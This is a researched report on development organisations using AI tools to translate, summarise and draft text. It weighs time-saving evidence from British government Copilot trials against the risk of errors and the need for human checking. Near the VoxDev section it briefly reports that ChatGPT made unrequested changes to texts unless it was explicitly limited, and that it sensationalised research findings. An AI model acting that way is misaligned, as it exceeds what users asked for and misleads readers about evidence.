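# AI for translation, summaries and drafts in development organisations: time saved, risk of error and human checking

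## What development organisations hand to AI, and what they still check

Development organisations work on economic development or humanitarian aid. They include development banks, UN agencies, aid ministries, charities, and the research and communication groups that serve them. Much of their output is text. Development banks publish long research reports, with short versions for officials who won't read the full ones. Aid agencies write project proposals, progress reports to donors, situation reports during floods, and notices that tell people where to collect food or how to register for a payment. Research groups turn academic papers into briefs and blogs. Staff now use AI tools for much of this work, mostly translating, summarising and drafting, and organisations usually say that a person still checks the result.

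### More languages, less money

Each additional language requires another version of the same text. AFD, the French development agency, works in more than 120 countries and publishes in French, English, Spanish and Portuguese. It has also begun to publish some articles, research documents and videos in Vietnamese, Arabic and Swahili. The World Bank offers its blog site in seven languages and issues short versions of its yearly flagship report for readers of other languages, such as *La promesa de la inteligencia artificial* (2026) in Spanish. An organisation that published everything in seven languages would need six translations of each text, and people able to read all six before publication.

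Funding for this work has been shrinking. VoxDev, a website that explains research in development economics to policymakers, is one of the small publishers facing both tighter funding and a growing workload. In its review of the year, VoxDev (2024) named falling aid budgets among the setbacks of 2024 and reported that it had covered more research than ever and was nearing half a million users for the year. In 2025 the United States made deep cuts to USAID, its aid agency. Edmund Malesky (2025), director of the Duke Center for International Development, called that year the most challenging in the centre's four decades.

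Jocelyn Cheng (2025), in *Development organizations need an action plan for AI adoption*, recommends that organisations with less money use AI for grant writing, donor reports and communications. Cheng has a commercial interest in this advice because she founded a firm that helps organisations adopt AI. Respond Crisis Translation, a translators' group that opposes unsupervised machine translation, has the opposite interest, but it also links AI use to money, reporting that aid organisations are adopting these tools to cut costs.

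### Three tasks, and how they go wrong

Translation here means using an AI tool to put a text into another language while keeping its meaning. Summarising means using it to shorten a text to its main points. Drafting means using it to write new text from instructions, notes or source documents, which a person then finishes. A bilingual reader can check a translation against the original. Someone checking a summary against the original must also judge what the tool left out. A draft may mix sentences based on a source with sentences that have none.

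Translations, summaries and drafts usually come from a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to estimate which word or word fragment is likely to come next. The program picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the process, hundreds of times for a single page. Since the training text is mostly competent prose, the output usually is too, and it can even match the tone of a donor report. But this process doesn't check whether a sentence is true. *AI Transcription and Translation in Journalism*, a Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) review of 55 studies and articles, concludes that such models have no way to determine truth. That is a little too strong for the tools of 2026, many of which look up documents before they answer. Still, a false sentence reads as smoothly as a true one, so editors can no longer rely on clumsy writing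 as a sign of careless content.

A consequential error, unlike a clumsy phrase, changes what a reader would believe or do, and it can come from a small change in wording. VoxDev (2026) reported in its newsletter that a given amount of extreme cold in the Peruvian Highlands raises the probability that a woman suffers violence from her partner by 0.5 percentage points, or one woman in 200. Suppose an AI summary changed this to 0.5 per cent. If one woman in ten suffered such violence to begin with, the effect would shrink to one in 2,000, but the sentence would read just as well.

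A hallucination is content that a model states as fact but that has no basis in the source or the world, such as an invented citation. In an example from outside the development sector, 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles* reports that Wikipedia editors found AI-translated articles with swapped sources, new unsourced sentences and paragraphs that drew on unrelated material. The editors then restricted a number of the contributors who had been paid to make the translations. Many people use the word more loosely, and the software developer Simon Willison quotes with approval a complaint that "hallucination" has come to cover any mistake or imperfect summary. In the case that prompted the complaint, the model had correctly summarised web pages that were themselves wrong, which is not a hallucination in the strict sense. Because the summary matched its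 sources, an editor could have caught the error only by checking the facts.

### Checking, and who is able to do it

Human verification means that a person checks an AI output against its source or the facts before anyone uses it. How much checking a text needs depends in part on the stakes, meaning the loss an uncorrected error would cause, no matter who bears it. An awkward title on a blog loses the blog a few readers. Respond Crisis Translation attributes a rejected asylum claim to machine translation from Dari and Pashto. In that case the applicant bore the loss, while whoever had decided to do without a translator got the saving. Rest of World, a technology news site, may hold a story back from machine translation if the subject is sensitive or the software translates it poorly.

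The other consideration is verifiability, meaning how easily and reliably a checker can find the errors in an output. This depends on who the checker is. An economist can test an English summary of an economics paper in minutes, but unless she reads Swahili, she can do little more with the Swahili version than see whether the numbers match.

AI tools are often weakest in the languages where outside help would be most useful. The Center for Global Development's *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World’s Languages* says that AI systems poorly represent the languages and local conditions of 4 billion people, and mentions reports of mistranslated farming and medical advice. The post also warns that official figures for how many languages a model covers have not meant that it works reliably in local communities.

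Some organisations publish automatic translations and leave readers to check them. Data for Impact's *GTranslate Disclaimer* warns visitors to a development project's website that the computer-generated versions may contain inaccuracies, omissions or misinterpretations. The *Disclaimer* from IDI, which supports national audit offices, declines to guarantee its translations and leaves their use to the reader's discretion. Such notices are honest and cost almost nothing, but people who need a translation usually cannot read the original, so they are the least able to check it.

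Citations are more useful to a reader. The World Bank's *AVA (ai)* answers questions from a fixed library of the Bank's research, in the language of the question, and cites the reports. 3ie, which funds and collects impact evaluations, has been building a similar assistant, DevChat, on a repository of more than 18,000 evaluations. Citations make answers easier to check, but someone still has to check them, and a reader who gets an answer in one language may find that the cited report is in another.

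Even when an organisation says its own people were involved, it can be vague about what they did. A French podcast episode on the World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* is labelled as generated by AI and guided by experts. "Guided" could mean that an expert compared every claim with the report, or that an expert chose the chapters.

### VoxDev, task by task

VoxDev has been much more specific about its own practice. *How are we using AI at VoxDev?* (VoxDev, 2025) describes a team of two full-time staff, Oliver Hanney and Emaan Siddique. They oversee five to eight articles and one or two podcasts a week, along with a monthly literature review, webinars and blogs. They have help from a podcast producer, an editorial board and colleagues at CEPR, the research network that supports the site. Hanney wrote the post in May 2025, after more than a year of using mainly ChatGPT, and thought two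 people could not keep up this output without AI.

He had handed over dull tasks most fully. AI puts references into the house style, checks that the citations in the text and the reference list match, and changes American spelling to British. He thinks it makes fewer mistakes than a human, but even for these tasks he has to write explicit limits into the prompt, or the model makes changes that nobody asked for. He also asks for ten titles at a time. Occasionally he can use one of them, but more often he combines words and phrases from several.

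The editors check the podcast write-ups much more closely. Otter AI, a transcription tool, turns the episode into text. The editors paste the transcript into ChatGPT and ask for a 1,200-word summary in VoxDev's style, with exact quotations. They then edit the draft until they are satisfied that it represents the research accurately, and confirm the quotations by listening to the episode again. Listening can catch words that Otter AI transcribed wrongly as well as quotations that ChatGPT invented, whereas comparing the quotations with the transcript would catch only the invented ones.

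The two editors still make larger edits to structure, tone and flow themselves. In Hanney's experience, the models sensationalised results and made mistakes when they summarised specific findings. He could have fixed these problems with more prompting, but found it quicker to do the work by hand. He also found the models very bad at writing introductions and conclusions. For his own blogs, he does let AI summarise research and then edits the summaries. He thinks he is well placed to do this because he reads so much of the field.

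VoxDev does not use AI in its editorial review. It lets authors use AI for their drafts because Hanney and Siddique both read every article, and Hanney is confident that they catch hallucinations as they catch the odd human mistake. He may be right, but the post gives no count of errors found or missed and no record of hours. It is good evidence of what a small team does, but it doesn't show much about how well that works. His complaints are about ChatGPT as it was in early 2025, and newer models may well exaggerate less.

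VoxDev had not yet started using AI for translation. Hanney called it "a big one" and wrote that VoxDev was actively exploring how to do it well. The list of possible uses also included an AI search of the site's content. By July 2026 the VoxDev site had a search box labelled "New AI search" that invited visitors to ask a question. The page had no language menu and no link for reporting errors. The 2025 post gives an email address, but for sharing ideas and experiences of using AI. If the new search writes its own answers, as many such tools do, VoxDev's readers now see AI text that neither editor has read.

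VoxDev's pace of publication has not slowed. Its weekly newsletter from late March 2026 lists seven pieces of research and two podcast episodes, near the top of the range that Hanney gave ten months earlier. One week proves little, but VoxDev's page *Recent work by Oliver Hanney* also shows that a second podcast launched that January. The supply of papers to summarise may grow too. In *There is no randomising a technological revolution*, Hanney describes academics excited about doubling their productivity, and calls for a new platform to screen papers and publish accessible summaries of the reliable ones. He has pitched the idea, so far without success.

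### How common this is

Other development organisations give AI similar work to VoxDev's. The International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI) runs a common standard for data on aid, and Open Data Services wrote a report for it on AI in the sector. IATI's *Artificial Intelligence in Development & Humanitarian Systems* (2025), which presents the findings, reports that organisations already use AI to translate, summarise and search. One system, GANNET, produces situation reports in near real time. These examples show that the practice exists, but not how many people follow it.

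The survey figures Cheng cites add only a little more evidence. She reports that more than half of the nonprofit staff surveyed across New York State used AI at work, but only 11% received any guidelines on it. She also reports that 92% of nonprofits feel unprepared for AI. She gives no sample sizes, and the New York nonprofits may include theatres and food banks as well as aid groups. Guidelines are not quite the same as a written policy, so we can't tell from the 11% figure what share of aid agencies have one. It would be unwise to apply any of these percentages to UN bodies or development banks, which have legal departments and often their own translation services.

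Still, the gap between use and guidance in New York is wide. IDinsight's *Adapting for impact* similarly reports from advisory work that many social-sector organisations are eager to use AI but often lack a technical plan and the resources to carry one out. Where an employer gives no guidance, each member of staff decides alone how much to check. Cheng wrote her own article with Claude, an AI model, then edited the draft, cross-checked all the references and ran the text past ChatGPT. She estimates that AI saved her about five hours. A colleague with a donor report due that evening might check much less, and an organisation without rules would have no way of knowing.

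## How much time is saved once checking is counted

An estimate like Cheng's five hours is hard to use without knowing whether she subtracted the time she spent cross-checking references. Net time saving is the time a task takes without AI, minus the time people spend prompting the tool, checking the result and correcting it. People tend to remember the gross saving, which leaves out checking and correcting, because the draft appears in seconds and checking it takes much longer.

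### A three-hour brief

Suppose a research officer needs 180 minutes to write a two-page brief on a long report, including a final read-through. With an AI tool, she spends 10 minutes on the prompt and gets a draft almost at once, a gross saving of 170 minutes. She then spends 45 minutes comparing the draft with the report and 25 minutes correcting it, which reduces her net saving to 100 minutes. If a poor draft needs 90 minutes of checking and 90 of correcting, the brief takes her 190 minutes, 10 more than it would have taken without the tool.

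She will also give up on some drafts. Suppose she abandons one in five after writing the prompt and checking the output, then writes the brief by hand. She loses the 55 minutes spent on each abandoned draft, so her average saving falls to 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 55, or 69 minutes. If a colleague also spends half an hour checking each draft she keeps, which nobody would have asked for with a handwritten brief, the average drops to 45 minutes. The officer may not notice the time her colleague spends, so if her employer asks how much time AI saves her, she may well overstate it.

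In this example, a better model might cut the correcting from 25 minutes to 5. It would do much less for the 45 minutes of checking, because the officer would still have to compare the same claims with the same report to know whether they are right. If she checked less, her measured saving would go up, but the harm would appear only when a reader acted on an error. A figure for time saved therefore means little without some record of how much checking people did.

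### Reported minutes, timed tasks and finished work

Most published figures come from employers asking staff how many minutes the tool saves them. These surveys can reach thousands of people, but each person has to guess how long the work would have taken without the tool. In timed tasks, researchers avoid this guesswork by giving the same job to people with and without the tool and measuring how long they take. However, the jobs are usually short and artificial, and the timing stops when participants hand in their work, so it excludes any time others spend correcting it.

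The third measure is finished output per person, which is the number of texts of acceptable quality that a team completes over some months, divided by the number of staff. The UN's translation services already set workload standards of this kind. A director deciding on a budget would most want this measure, but it requires a way to hold quality constant and a count from before the team started using the tool, which VoxDev, for one, has not published.

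These measures can disagree even when everyone reports honestly. A member of staff may report saving half an hour and do well in a timed test, while her team finishes no more work than before. For example, if she drafts a report two days early but the director signs it no sooner, it still goes out on the same date.

In the best-known timed experiment on writing, *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave short writing tasks to 453 professionals and let a random half use ChatGPT. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40% and raised graded quality by 18%. The experiment was careful, but it tested an early version of ChatGPT on invented tasks, where nobody depended on the facts being right. Development banks, UN agencies and charities do not appear to have published anything comparable on their own text work with the tools of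 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from British ministries, where staff write briefings, summaries and emails much like those of an aid agency.

### Copilot in the British civil service

Microsoft 365 Copilot puts a language model inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a trial from the end of September to the end of December 2024 with 20,000 staff in twelve public bodies, including the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, which runs British aid.

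Towards the end, 7,115 users estimated their average daily time saving in a survey by choosing a band, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts took the middle of each band, counted the top band as 60 minutes, and got an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. About 17% of users noticed no clear saving. Drafting documents brought the largest saving, at 24 minutes. Policy staff had more trouble, particularly when sources contained conflicting opinions, as the sources for a development brief usually do.

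Counting the top band as 60 minutes probably lowers the average a little, but differences between people who answered the survey and those who didn't may raise it by much more. Only 2% of respondents had never used the tool, while the usage records showed about a fifth of licence holders inactive in a typical month. If everyone who didn't answer had saved nothing, which is surely too harsh an assumption, the average across all 20,000 would be about 9 minutes.

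The Government Digital Service was fairly careful with its own figure. It advised reading self-reported savings alongside other research, and acknowledged that it could not identify how people had spent the time saved. Microsoft, which sells the tool, was less careful and presented the 26 minutes as "a significant productivity boost" when scaled across the public workforce. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, also said that the pilot highlighted significant productivity boosts, according to ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks*. *AI in Government* (2025), a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament's website, called the methodology robust. But nobody in the trial had counted finished work, so the claims about productivity went beyond the evidence.

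A later study, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), included a comparison group. It surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 colleagues without a licence in early 2025. After adjusting for differences in job, grade, demographics and keenness on AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks.

The same users reported larger savings when asked directly. Some 30% said they saved more than an hour a day, 33% said half an hour to an hour, and 27% said less than half an hour. Averaged by the method used in the cross-government trial, these answers give about 37 minutes a day. The comparison with non-users doesn't cover exactly the same tasks, but it suggests that users saved only around half as much as they believed. The true saving may be even smaller, because staff had volunteered for licences or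 been nominated by colleagues, nobody took measurements before the trial, and both groups reported on themselves.

The tax authority, HMRC, found a still smaller saving. Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline* reports that HMRC allocated 3,000 licences at random across its roles, so that it would not hear mainly from enthusiasts. After adjusting for uneven use and for bias in who answered, HMRC put the saving at 2–3% of the working week, which is about an hour for someone working full time, or 12 minutes a day. The fall from 26 minutes to 19 to 12 is what one would expect if enthusiasm had inflated the first figure, but the departments did different work, so the difference may not be due to method alone.

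Saving an hour a week can be enough to justify buying an AI tool, and HMRC evidently thinks so. Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI* reports that the department ordered 32,000 licences and that staff who want one must complete a 90-minute training session. Someone who saves an hour a week would make up that time in a week and a half.

### Unused drafts and extra tasks

The most useful data on where time savings are lost come from the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The department had 1,000 licences for the last three months of 2024 and gave about 70% to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. Around one week in November, users kept a diary of each task they did with Copilot. They recorded how many hours it took, how many they thought it would have taken otherwise, whether they used the output, and whether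 they would have done the task without Copilot. The evaluators analysed 300 diaries, about a third of those they had asked for, covering 1,424 tasks.

They then made two corrections, counting the time spent as a loss if someone had thrown the output away or had done the task only because Copilot was there.

| Task | Hours saved, first estimate | After counting unused output as a loss | After counting extra tasks as a loss too |
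|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a document | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Research summaries | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Drafting a document | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Making images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Meeting notes | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Slides | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Email summaries | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Writing emails | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Drafting kept most of its time saving after the two corrections. Editing at first looked like a better use of the tool than drafting, but the corrections removed three quarters of its saving, nearly all because people were doing editing they would not otherwise have done. Image tasks went from saving an average of an hour and a half to losing half an hour. If we multiply each average by the number of tasks in the diaries, the corrections remove more than half of the total time saved, leaving roughly two hours a week for each person who kept a diary.

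The second correction can understate the benefit to development organisations because it counts every minute spent on extra tasks as waste. A Swahili version of a brief that nobody would have paid a translator to produce is an extra task by this definition, but it might be the most valuable thing the organisation did that week. The method seems about right for a decorative picture on an internal slide. An organisation copying this design should probably add a question about whether anybody needed the extra work.

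In the diaries, users reported spending less time on quality assurance than they would have without Copilot in 51% of cases for emails and 48% for meeting notes. For slides, however, they reported more checking in 30% of cases. Users may have checked less because the text had fewer errors to begin with, or because they trusted it too readily. If they trusted it too readily, part of the measured time saving comes from checks they skipped.

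Because diaries depend on guesswork, the evaluators also watched eleven staff at work. Six had Copilot and five did not, and an analyst who didn't know who had used it marked the results out of five. In one session, three people with Copilot and two without wrote a summary comparing two reports, then a short email about them for senior colleagues. The summary took an average of 12 minutes 37 seconds with Copilot and 41 minutes 34 seconds without it, and scored 4 for accuracy with Copilot and 2.5 without. The email took almost the same time, at 7 minutes 30 seconds with Copilot and 7 minutes 43 seconds without.

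In the other session, with three people in each group, Copilot users analysed a spreadsheet less accurately and more slowly, taking about 25 minutes against 20 and a half, although the diaries had shown a saving on data analysis. They finished a presentation slide nearly eight minutes sooner, but their slides scored 1.5 for accuracy against a perfect 5. The saving would disappear if correcting a slide took more than eight minutes, but the session did not time corrections. With two or three people in a group, one slow participant can change the averages a lot, and the department treats these results only as a supplement to the diaries.

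The evaluators found no evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. Six colleagues without licences, chosen because their jobs were like the users', also told the evaluators they had seen no improvement. Some readers have treated this as stronger evidence than it is. Productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation, the team collected little data on it, and six colleagues could easily miss a gain of two hours a week. The finding leaves open whether productivity rose, and it certainly doesn't support the language of the press releases.

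### The Foreign Office's evidence reviews

One pilot did take place inside development work. The Knowledge for Development and Diplomacy programme (K4DD) writes evidence reviews at the request of the UK Foreign Office, often on new or thinly researched questions. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten researchers who tried AI tools on 19 of the programme's products between October 2024 and April 2025. Fifteen were rapid evidence reviews, each with a budget of six research days. The others were an annotated bibliography, a one-day summary of new literature and two longer reports budgeted at 20 research days each.

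The researchers used a general chat tool, a research assistant that searches academic papers and, for one product only, a program for managing systematic reviews. After each product they filled in a form, and the team sorted their statements into positive, negative and mixed. On speed, 44% of statements were positive and 6% negative, but the 6% was a single statement about the systematic review program. On quality, only 22% were positive and 28% negative. In both cases the rest were mixed. All these percentages are based on very few statements.

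The researchers rated the two main tools differently on speed and quality. For the chat tool, 63% of statements on speed were positive, but only 13% of those on quality were, and half of the statements on quality were negative. For the research assistant, 33% of statements were positive on both speed and quality. So the researchers thought the faster tool gave the worse material. In terms of the three-hour brief, the chat tool saved a lot of time before checking but left a good deal of checking and correcting to do.

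It is not known how much time the tools saved, because researchers in the pilot rated their speed but did not record hours worked with and without them. The team did report concerns about how long the tools took to use. Across three polls, average agreement that the tools were fast fell from 3.5 out of 5 to 3.2, then rose to 4.0. The average rating for quality was 2.9 in the final poll, just below neutral. Some researchers still became more positive about the tools. None called themselves careful optimists at the start, but three of the ten did by the end.

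The team also charted each product by how easy the tool was to use and how much it helped answer the question. They rated the tools "ideal" for 4 of the 19 queries, "tolerable" for 1, "superficial" for 11 and of no use for 3. The tools helped most at the beginning, when a researcher was getting to know a subject and settling the scope of the question. Even a large gain at that stage saves little time overall. If getting to know the subject takes half a day out of six and AI halves it, the review takes 4% less time.

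Two rules limit what readers can conclude from this pilot. Avis and colleagues told the researchers not to use AI to generate text for the reviews, and prohibited them from uploading documents, for legal and confidentiality reasons. Many tools require users to own the copyright in whatever they upload, and researchers summarising other people's papers do not. These precautions were sensible, but they ruled out drafting and most summarising of full papers, the two tasks that did best in the business department's diaries. The pilot therefore mainly tested AI for searching and getting an initial overview of a topic.

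The tools are also old. The chat tool ran on models such as GPT-4, and testing ended more than a year before the paper came out. The paper includes an example of how quickly such results go out of date. In 2023 the researchers Haman and Školník found that two-thirds of the papers ChatGPT offered them did not exist, and advised against using it for research. Two years later they repeated the test with a newer version that searches the web at length, and strongly recommended it. If the K4DD pilot were repeated, some queries might well move out of the "superficial" group, but complex questions with scattered and disputed evidence would still take a person a long time to check.

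### Where the saved time goes

An organisation can turn saved time into more output, better work or a smaller payroll. Staff tend to choose the first two. Among users at the Department for Work and Pensions who had saved time, 89% said they moved on to other tasks, and around 60% said they used it to improve their work or to plan. Interviewees at the Department for Business and Trade mentioned strategic work, training sessions and a lunchtime walk. Time spent on a walk can be worthwhile, but it won't show up in a count of finished reports.

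Better work is the hardest of these to verify. In the pensions department's survey, 73% of users said that their output had improved, and the comparison with non-users also favoured Copilot, but both results relied on people rating their own work. If a research officer uses her saved 100 minutes to phone the author of the report and ask about an odd result, she improves the brief without producing any more briefs, and an employer who looks only at output per person would conclude that AI had made no difference.

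Small time savings are difficult to turn into job cuts. Saving 19 minutes a day for each of the 3,549 licence holders at the pensions department is equivalent, on paper, to about 150 full-time jobs. But the time comes in pieces of a few minutes from thousands of people, all of whom are still needed. Cuts are much easier where one task makes up the whole job, as translation does for a translator. Respond Crisis Translation says aid organisations adopt machine translation to save money. They can cut a translator's post, but not that of a programme officer who writes the occasional brief. However, the translator may also be the only person able to check the machine's output. Cutting the post then removes both the salary and the cost of checking from the accounts, so the saving looks larger than it would if the translator still read the text.

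### Small organisations, and everyone who has to read the result

There is a good case that small organisations gain most from AI, because their work is slower without it and the possible time saving is therefore bigger. A development bank with a translation service can use a professional, while in a charity with four staff a programme manager may have to struggle through a donor report in her third language, or the report may not be written at all. In interviews at the Department for Business and Trade, people whose first language is not English described benefits for their writing. Staff there also thought Copilot suited jobs with a heavy administrative load, which include nearly every job in a very small charity.

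Small teams can also use the saved time immediately when the same person drafts, checks and publishes the text, without going through a committee. Some teams, such as VoxDev's two editors, already read everything before publication, so they would have done part of the checking anyway. The subscription is affordable. K4DD's research assistant cost £450 a year for each person. If an hour of staff time costs £30, the subscription costs the same as 15 hours of work a year, or about 20 minutes a week.

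Other work doesn't shrink with the size of the staff. Before K4DD's ten researchers started, someone had to check each tool's terms on copyright, data protection and liability. Some suppliers' terms make the user pay the supplier's legal costs in a copyright case, without limit. Avis and colleagues could consult specialists at the universities involved, and they recommend that institutions pay for helpdesks, training and advisory committees. A charity with four staff has none of these. It may also have nobody else who can read the language of its translation, or who knows the subject well enough to question a summary. I think small organisations have a persuasive case for using AI to draft text on subjects they know, but a weak one for using it to produce text that none of their staff can check. We can't confirm this from the trials, since they all took place in large ministries or, in K4DD's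 case, with the support of universities.

These calculations leave out the reader's time. Suppose the research officer saves 100 minutes on her brief, but it is somewhat longer than it would have been because extra length now takes her no effort. If 50 officials each need two more minutes to read it, their extra reading time cancels out the saving. An extra brief that nobody asked for is worse, because all the time spent reading it is additional. In the business department's diaries, writing emails was the second most common use of Copilot, and summarising written communications such as emails was the third. Some of those summaries may well have been of emails that Copilot had helped to lengthen, in which case both the sender and the recipient would report a time saving.

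This objection applies to some tasks much more than to others. A good summary reduces reading time. A translation doesn't give anyone more to read, since each reader opens only one version, and it saves time for someone who reads Vietnamese more easily than English. Readers are most likely to lose time when AI is used for drafting, and donor reports are probably the clearest example. A charity that can produce forty pages as easily as fifteen has some reason to send forty, and the donor's programme officer, who has thirty grantees, has to find the time to read them or ask an AI tool for a summary.

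## What makes a task low-stakes

The research officer with the three-hour brief could save 170 minutes instead of 100 by sending out the draft unread. Whether that is sensible depends largely on the stakes, meaning how much harm an uncorrected error would do, and for some texts it would be. The stakes are separate from how often errors occur. A better model may get the dose wrong in fewer health leaflets, but a patient who follows one of the wrong leaflets faces the same harm.

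In *Risk Management in Translation*, Pym (2025) applies a similar idea to translation as a whole. He sees the translator's job as managing the risk that communication fails, rather than producing an equivalent of the original.

### Five parts of a loss

Suppose an aid agency uses AI to translate a web page about a cash payment, and the translation sends people to the wrong registration office. The severity of the error is the harm to each person who acts on it, say two hours of wasted travel. If 40 people a day follow the page, they lose 80 hours a day between them. The total grows until someone notices the error, reaching 240 hours after three days and 2,400 hours after thirty.

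Most applicants sent to the wrong address can go to the right office the next day, so the error is largely reversible. If it happens on the last day of registration, each of them loses the whole payment. It also matters who bears the loss. Here the applicants do, while the agency gets a few annoyed phone calls, so the agency is less likely to notice the loss even though it is no smaller.

*SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), a British government-funded framework for humanitarian organisations, rates the consequences of error from low to high. The lowest tier covers outputs that are advisory, easily reversible and mostly internal, and the highest covers systems that directly affect people's access to assistance, protection or information. Teams are also meant to consider when a harm would appear and which groups would suffer it.

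### The same text, used twice

The stakes of a text depend on what people do with it. The same words can be harmless in one use and damaging in another, so classifying blogs and summaries as low-stakes and contracts as high-stakes is unreliable.

How much a translation error matters depends on where it appears and whether it can be corrected. If an AI tool turns "in the past seven days" into "in the past few days" in a blog about school meals, general readers get a slightly vaguer idea of the research, and an editor can correct the error in a minute. If the same error appears in a questionnaire about how often families skip meals, three thousand households answer the wrong question, while households interviewed in another language answer the right one. An analyst may then mistake the difference in wording for a difference in hunger. The answers can't be corrected afterwards. Repeating the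 survey at $40 an interview would cost $120,000, and it would be too late to ask about the week the researchers wanted to study.

The stakes of a summary can change even if nobody edits it. Suppose an AI summary of an evaluation leaves out that the results came only from the two districts that were easiest to reach. Twenty people hear it at a staff meeting, where the woman who ran the evaluation points out the omission. A month later, a colleague who missed the meeting pastes the summary into a board paper. The twelve board members, who haven't read the evaluation, vote to extend the programme to the whole country. The summary reaches fewer people the second time, but the loss is far greater, so audience size alone can be a poor guide to the stakes.

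Thousands of people may read a translated press notice about an irrigation project, but if it gets the minister's title wrong, someone rings up and the press office corrects it. A villager's complaint about the same project goes to a grievance office, where perhaps one case officer reads the translation. If "they took my field before paying me" becomes "they took my field after paying me", the officer may close the case. The villager can't read the English version and may never learn why. An organisation that ranks texts by type would probably check the press notice more carefully, because it carries the organisation's name.

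Classifying tasks by type is practical because staff don't have time to analyse the consequences of every email. A simple rule can still take some account of how a text will be used. The World Health Organization's *Internal facing* (2026) lets staff use approved AI translation tools for intranet pages, internal emails and internal training materials, with a disclaimer if only AI translated the text. WHO's *External facing* (2026) requires review and approval by the organisation's translation team for publications and official communications. This is a reasonable first sorting, but whether a text is internal is only a rough guide to its stakes, since a mistranslated training manual on handling infected samples could do more harm than a badly worded press release.

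McElhinney and colleagues run into the same difficulty. They distinguish tasks by use when they contrast translating a report into a language the user can read with translating speech during medical triage, where an error can kill someone. Elsewhere they judge by type of text, giving grant proposal writing as an example of a low-risk task. But donors often write the targets in a proposal into the grant agreement, so a charity whose draft says 60 wells instead of 16 may have promised 60. Categories are a useful default, as long as the person who knows what the text is for can overrule them.

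AI can also have a low-stakes role in a high-stakes text. The Disasters Emergency Committee, which raises money for 15 British aid charities, usually launches an appeal within 24 hours of approving it. Torchbox's *AI proofreader speeds up workflows for Disasters Emergency Committee* describes a tool that suggests corrections to appeal texts for staff to accept or ignore. Torchbox built the tool, so its account is not independent. Torchbox reports that the committee wanted a low-risk first pilot and tested the proofreader on a mock emergency, where 64% of participants said it helped them work faster. A bad suggestion does little harm if an experienced writer rejects it. But the tool also flags outdated statistics and factual errors, and if staff stopped checking for these themselves, any wrong figure it missed would reach donors.

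### Small errors with one cause

An organisation can reasonably accept some errors in routine texts. If it publishes 1,000 a year and one in fifty contains an error that wastes an hour of a reader's time, readers lose 20 hours in total, far less than checking every text would take. This reasoning works when the errors are unrelated. If a tool always translates "grant" as "loan" in one language, every notice about a grant in that language is wrong, and families who are afraid of debt may avoid all the grant schemes. Ten human translators would be unlikely to all make the same mistake, but several agencies using the same model might, and their notices would then seem to confirm each other.

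A single cause can ruin a whole set of texts, as happened in American disaster relief after the remains of Typhoon Merbok hit western Alaska in September 2022. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) hired the Californian translation company Accent on Languages, which as far as is known used no AI, to translate financial aid information into Yup'ik and Iñupiaq. About 10,000 people in the Yukon-Kuskokwim Delta speak Central Yup'ik, and some 3,000 people further north speak Iñupiaq. According to High Country News' *How Alaska Natives are underserved by emergency translation services*, more than half a dozen texts supposedly in Yup'ik consisted of phrases copied from a collection of folklore and language material gathered in the Russian Far East over 80 years earlier. The Iñupiaq pamphlet was in the wrong alphabet.

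KYUK's *FEMA under civil rights investigation after ‘unintelligible’ disaster relief application information* (2023) reports that Julia Jimmie, a translator at a public radio station in the region, couldn't understand FEMA's translations. By then FEMA had sent translations to at least two radio stations and two newspapers. Congressional staff also said they received the faulty Iñupiaq version at a large gathering of Alaska Natives a month after the storm, according to Alaska Public Media's *Lost in translation* (2023). FEMA removed the texts from its website and hired an Alaskan company to continue the work.

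The direct financial loss was tiny. Accent refunded the $3,385.13 it had billed for the two languages. Other consequences included a federal civil rights investigation and weeks in which people whose homes had been damaged lacked usable instructions in their own language. Alaska Natives also took the errors as an insult, because the federal government had once forbidden them to speak these languages. It is much harder to say how many people lost money. The Peninsula Clarion's *FEMA fires group for nonsensical Alaska Native translations* reports that FEMA approved about 1,300 people for assistance, but this figure excludes anyone who didn't apply because they couldn't read the instructions. FEMA said it had not distributed the translations widely.

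Errors with a shared cause are less of a worry because they are the easiest to find. A checker will see a fault that is in every text as soon as they read the first one, whereas if one text in fifty has an unrelated fault, reading ten texts gives only an 18% chance of finding any. Gary Holton, a linguist who knew the Russian collection, told High Country News that he needed less than 30 seconds to see that the forms were copied. FEMA would have avoided most of its trouble if one Yup'ik speaker had read one page.

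Somebody who can read the language has to check a text for errors before it goes out, but High Country News reports that agency staff rarely double-check translations. A language model would also be more likely than FEMA's contractor Accent to use the right alphabet and produce plausible sentences, so an outsider would be less likely to notice errors. An organisation that finds one fault should be suspicious of everything else from the same source. KYUK reported that, according to a federal spending database, FEMA had opened nearly $480,000 in other contracts with Accent since September 2022, though it was unclear how much of this FEMA had paid. KYUK (2025) later reported that the scandal led FEMA to change some of its policies for working with Alaska Native communities.

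### Routine texts that become evidence

People often reuse a text for a purpose its author never considered. A Pashto-speaking refugee applied for asylum in the United States with a written statement translated by an automated tool, which had changed "I" to "we". She had said in interviews that she was alone during a particular event, but the translation suggested she was with other people, and a judge rejected her claim over the discrepancy. Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) reports the case, citing Uma Mirkhail, a translator at Respond Crisis Translation who found the error in 2020, after the refusal.

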